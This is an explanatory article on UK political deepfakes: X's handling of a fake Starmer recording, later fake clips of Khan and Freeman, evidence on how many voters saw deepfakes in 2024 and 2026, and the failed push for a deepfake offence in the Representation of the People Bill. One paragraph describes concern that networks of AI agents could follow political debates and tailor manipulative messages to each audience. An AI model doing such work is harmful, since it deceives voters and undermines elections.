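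The episode shows that X was willing to enforce its rules against political fakes, but these cases were easier than Starmer's. Anyone could compare the Streeting video with the original broadcast, but the staff clip had no original. X also told the BBC that it would label media that broke its policy and remove accounts engaged in "platform manipulation". Because a network of users had coordinated their comments, X had grounds to suspend them without ruling on any recording. Nobody has reported similar coordination behind the staff clip. The network had also shared a fake "leaked" recording of Starmer insulting Labour supporters, which was much more like the staff clip. Readers added a note to the fake, but the BBC mentioned no warning from X.

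X has since rewritten the policy. X's *Authenticity* (2025), dated April and still on the company's site in June 2026, combines the rules on manipulated media, spam and impersonation. It keeps a broader version of the uncertainty clause, under which X "may not take action" whenever it cannot reliably determine that something is misleading media. The firmer sentence about false context is gone, so X can now act on a doubtful caption. But the rule no longer mentions "reason to believe", and X could leave up a recording like the staff clip as easily as before.

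X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), a filing required by state law, describes the rewrite as a merger of existing rules "without removing or changing any current policy language". But the attached comparison of old and new text shows that X cut its promise to err toward removal and the whole section on labelling misleading media. The filing still lists labels among the company's general options.

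X's practice also remains unclear. In March 2026, Wifredo Fernández, a director of global government affairs at X, answered questions from George Freeman, a Conservative MP. A deepfake video had shown Freeman announcing that he had joined another party. Fernández told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that X judges "widespread confusion" by the conversation on its own platform, including whether users have proposed a note or the person shown has publicly disputed the post. Meta's representative said that her company's fact-checkers had labelled the video and that Meta had shown it to fewer people. When Freeman asked whether X had taken any action, Fernández said he would have to check with his colleagues.

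## From election fears to the 2024 vote and the law in 2026

After the staff clip, people worried most about a similar recording in the last days of a campaign. Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told MPs on the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee in May 2026 that people had expected a single, very sophisticated deepfake to emerge a few days before the polls opened and destroy a candidate's reputation. The Slovak recording had made this seem plausible.

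The other fear was that voters would stop trusting recordings altogether. In a 2024 Ofcom survey cited in Full Fact's *Second reading briefing*, 56% of people were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on the general election, and 46% were unsure whether they had seen one. It is hard to address both fears at once, because telling voters to suspect any damaging clip helps against a last-minute fake but also makes them more likely to dismiss a genuine recording.

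### Preparing for a late fake

Labour prepared mainly by training campaigners and candidates to spot and report false clips. The government relied on its Defending Democracy Taskforce, which was less useful against domestic fakes because it focused on foreign interference.

In March 2024 Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer, proposed a cross-party pledge on deepfakes. The Conservatives who warned people about the staff clip had done so voluntarily. A pledge might have made such warnings routine, but it would not have bound anonymous users.

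Labour Together also proposed an exception to the limits on polling-day broadcasting. British broadcasters must stop discussing election issues once the polls open, so a fake released that morning could spread online all day while television and radio stations kept quiet. An exception would have let them warn voters, but they would first have had to establish that the recording was fake, which can take days.

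### The Khan recording and the return of the Liverpool clip

The next prominent case came a month after the Labour conference and had nothing to do with an election. In the days before Armistice Day in November 2023, a fake recording spread in which Sadiq Khan seemed to belittle Remembrance commemorations and say that a pro-Palestinian march planned for the same Saturday mattered more. Khan later told the BBC that it had almost caused "serious disorder". Counter-protesters clashed with police in central London that day, but many of them were already angry about the march, so it is hard to say how much the recording contributed. The case suggests that a fake can come at a bad time for its target even when no election is near.

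The Liverpool clip, which purported to capture the likely next prime minister insulting the city, spread again in the week of the July 2024 general election. This was the timing people had feared, but the clip was nine months old, and news organisations had widely reported it as fake when it first appeared.

It returned again on the eve of the party's 2025 conference, when Starmer was prime minister. Full Fact found one post on X with more than 270,000 views and one on TikTok with more than 240,000. Together they had about a third as many views as the staff clip had in its first few days. Labour has held its conference in Liverpool every year since 2022, so the speaker's complaint is topical each autumn. People can share the clip without the fact-check, and some of those who hear it each time presumably don't know it was debunked.

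### How many deepfakes voters saw in 2024

Alan Turing Institute researchers found 16 cases in the 2024 campaign in which deepfakes or other AI-made disinformation went viral. Stockwell told the committee that this was less than people had expected. In a poll by colleagues at the institute, about 6% of UK voters recalled seeing a specific political deepfake during the campaign.

The Electoral Commission's research found a much higher figure, with about a quarter of people reporting that they had seen or heard a deepfake. The two results are compatible because the questions differ. People can say they have come across a deepfake based on a vague impression or an obvious joke. Recalling a specific one means having noticed it, recognised it as fake and remembered it until the poll. The 6% figure is better evidence of how many fakes made a lasting impression, and the Commission's of how common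 people felt deepfakes to be.

Neither survey could count people who were fooled, since they would not know they had seen a deepfake. Florence Eshalomi, the Labour MP then chairing the committee, raised this with Stockwell and admitted that her own staff had once had to tell her a post was fake. Stockwell had no figure for such cases. Overcounting is also likely, because some respondents may have included real clips they mistook for fakes.

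The count of 16 is also incomplete, because researchers can find viral posts on public platforms far more easily than recordings shared in private messages. But a fake that reached enough people to swing a national result would have been hard to miss, and PoliticsHome reported that Stockwell found no evidence that AI had affected the outcome.

Some of the clearest harm in 2024 was to the people depicted in the fakes. Stockwell described deepfake pornography of female MPs, and violent comments against some of the politicians whom forgers had targeted. Such abuse could discourage people from standing for office even if it changed no votes.

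### Ten posts in 900,000

The Electoral Commission ran a pilot to look for political deepfakes online for the May 2026 elections. Stockwell told the committee that the pilot had analysed 900,000 posts and found 10 that caused concern. Like the 2024 count, this is evidence that there was no flood of convincing fakes aimed at the vote.

The count depends on what the Commission was looking for and how reliable the detection was. Stockwell described the ten as posts that could damage the election process or people's understanding of how to vote. A recording of a party leader swearing at an employee does not obviously do either, so such a search might have missed the staff clip. If software had wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine posts, it would have produced about 9,000 false alarms, so people presumably reviewed the results before arriving at ten. The number of fakes the software missed is unknown.

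Marianna Spring, the BBC's social media investigations correspondent, gave the same committee a much less reassuring picture of those elections. Spring had found AI-generated videos of people in supermarkets complaining about halal meat and of protesters at supposedly patriotic events. Some accounts only about six months old were getting millions of views for a single post. Spring traced many of the videos to people in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives, some of whom seemed only to want clicks.

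The two accounts do not conflict, because the people in these videos are invented and a search for deepfakes of politicians would not find them. The videos also give viewers little to check. A fact-checker can investigate whether Starmer said something, but a video of an invented shopper contains no claim about a real person. Its effect comes from the impression it leaves of the country.

### Why views do not measure changed votes

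The most quoted figure about the staff clip is its 1.5 million views, but this is a poor measure of its political effect. Britain had about 48 million registered voters in 2024. Even if every view had come from a different voter, only about 3% of the electorate would have heard the recording. The real share was smaller, because some people played it more than once and others lived abroad or were too young to vote.

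People who heard the recording may not have believed it. Spring told MPs that people often watch outrageous posts out of curiosity. Some of those who did believe it would never have voted Labour. Others might have forgotten it by July. Stockwell thinks one deepfake alone is probably not enough to change voters' behaviour, because they see so much material over the weeks or months of a campaign.

Nobody has published a comparison of people who heard the staff clip with similar people who did not, which researchers would need to measure its effect. The clip did not prevent Labour's landslide, but the party's large lead could have hidden a small effect that could matter in a close contest.

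Asking voters directly is not much better. Several people told Spring that AI videos showing British cities in decline had affected how they voted in the 2026 local elections. They may have been right, but people don't always know why they voted as they did, and those who already disliked the government may have sought out the videos. Spring also saw commenters who wrote that they knew a video was AI-generated and agreed with it anyway, so a label would not have changed their minds.

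### From one decisive fake to many forgettable ones

Because of such evidence, researchers now focus less on the single devastating clip. Stockwell thought fakes might have more effect if people encountered them constantly, and Spring described a "drip, drip, drip" that continued outside campaign periods. Fake videos that PoliticsHome described before the May 2026 elections fit this pattern. The videos, many of which used manipulated footage of senior politicians, including Starmer, announced invented policies such as a 32-hour working week and a duty to notify the government of large cash withdrawals. These claims are much less dramatic than a leaked tirade, and producers can make hundreds of such videos.

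Foreign governments have also been experimenting with producing content in large quantities, and have sometimes made mistakes. Stockwell told MPs that a Russian-linked network had targeted British readers in 2024 with a fake news article that still contained the instructions to the AI system, including words to the effect that Russia was good and Ukraine was bad. Stockwell was more concerned about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. A network of them could follow political arguments on social media, write messages to suit each audience and revise them as people responded.

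The fear that deepfakes would erode trust has proved better founded than the fear that a single fake would decide an election. In 2024 the Turing researchers repeatedly found commenters under political posts asking how they could know whether something was a deepfake, and some remained unsure after fact-checkers had debunked it. The campaign had only 16 viral cases, so publicity about deepfakes may have caused some of this confusion. The comments don't show how common such doubt was among voters who never comment.

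A convincing fake could still appear late in a campaign. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told PoliticsHome that attempts to influence elections had until recently been "pretty crude". He thought it was as irresponsible to dismiss the future risk as it had been to exaggerate the effect so far. Forgers have much better tools in 2026, so the 2024 evidence is a poor guide to what they could do now.

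### The offences that ministers relied on

Before the election, members of the House of Lords tried to make political deepfakes a crime. An amendment published in February 2024, in the House of Lords' *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024), would have made creating or sharing them punishable by up to five years in prison. It would also have added the offence to the Online Safety Act's list of crimes that platforms must take active steps against. X could then have faced pressure from Ofcom, not just a request from Labour, over a clip like the fake Starmer audio.

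Ministers refused to legislate that April. On 8 May a minister told the Lords that existing offences dealt with deepfakes meant to influence elections, naming foreign interference, false communications and offences under the Representation of the People Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 8th May 2024* (2024).

Each of these would be difficult to apply to the staff clip. The foreign interference offence requires a link to a foreign power, and nobody has found one. The false communications offence, which came into force after the clip appeared, covers people who knowingly send false information intending to cause their audience "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm, but someone who fakes a politician's outburst usually wants to mislead or amuse the audience. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 comes closest. It makes publishing false statements about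 a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect an election a crime, but the general election had not yet been called in October 2023.

A clearer case came in October 2025, with the deepfake video of George Freeman's supposed defection to Reform UK. Freeman could deny that he had defected, and his continued membership of the Conservative Party proved it. According to Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, he reported the video to the Metropolitan Police, who told him that it did not meet the legal test for a crime. The gap in the law is therefore not only a matter of proof, since even an undisputed fake of a sitting MP can be legal.

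Politicians can sue for defamation, but Mortimer pointed out that this is expensive and that the accounts responsible are often anonymous. No one appears to have been prosecuted for malicious communications over political deepfakes.

### The Representation of the People Bill

The government introduced a large elections bill in February 2026. Its main measures include votes at 16, automatic voter registration and tighter rules on donations, but the original version had nothing specific on deepfakes. According to Full Fact, its chief executive, Chris Morris, told MPs in March that the bill "falls significantly short of its original aims".

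Full Fact proposed two changes. The first was for the government to issue guidance on whether section 106 and other election offences cover synthetic or manipulated media, and to amend the offences if they do not. Section 106 dates from the era of printed leaflets, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a deepfake as a "false statement". Full Fact argued that police, prosecutors and platforms might each interpret the section differently during a campaign. The Electoral Commission and the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs that examined the security of candidates, also wanted the offence updated. Zöe Franklin, a Liberal Democrat member of that group, made the same case in the Commons, as Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* records.

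Full Fact's other proposal was to require campaigners to label any material in which they had altered a political figure's voice or image, and to impose civil penalties on those who did not. This would make parties more honest about their own adverts, but it would not have affected the staff clip, because an anonymous user trying to pass off a fake as a leak has no reason to label it.

Some Labour MPs also broke with their party to demand tougher rules on deepfakes and cryptocurrency donations, according to Byline Times' *11 Loopholes in Labour’s Elections Bill which MPs are Pushing to Close* (2026). At the bill's report stage on 2 September, Eshalomi, by then the minister for democracy, proposed a new clause to stop parties accepting cryptocurrency donations, as Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) shows. The Commons passed the bill that day and it went to the Lords on 3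 September, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). MPs had not added a ban on political deepfakes, and peers took up the demand for one.

On 30 November the government rejected it. Ayesha Hazarika, a Labour peer, had cited the Freeman video and a fake in which Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw from Ireland's presidential election. Mortimer reported that the government answered that there was no "reliable" way to tell what was AI-generated.

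This is close to the reason X had given for leaving up the staff clip, and it has the same weakness. Detection software is often unreliable, but prosecutors need not depend on it. Freeman's case did not require it, and in other cases police might find the original files on a suspect's computer. An offence based on falsehood, like section 106, would not require proof that AI was involved. The government's argument is stronger for a recording like the staff clip, because a jury would have to be sure that it was fake.

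Free speech is a better reason for caution. Voters have long mocked politicians by inventing quotes for them, and a broad offence would leave police to decide which fakes were jokes. Spring described a creator who made absurd videos of a water park and zoo in Croydon, south London, some with labels claiming that taxpayers had paid for them. The creator seemed to find them funny, but some residents thought they reinforced racist stereotypes. If the staff clip was a joke, it would have been similarly hard to judge. An offence could also help a politician caught by a genuine recording, who could call it a deepfake and report the leaker to the police.

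Full Fact accepted part of this objection and wanted any amendment to protect satire, parody and legitimate political expression. It argues that doubt about the law weakens deterrence in the final days before a vote, when a fake could do most damage. Updating section 106 would be a much narrower step than the ban the government rejected. It would apply only to false statements about candidates meant to affect an election, and the existing offence already spares people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they published. The updated offence would therefore probably not have covered either Freeman's video or the staff clip, because neither appeared during an election campaign.

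The bill was still in committee in the Lords in late November 2026, with other amendments awaiting debate, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment 251 to Representation of the People Bill*. Peers can raise deepfakes again at the report stage, but MPs would have to agree to any change before it became law.
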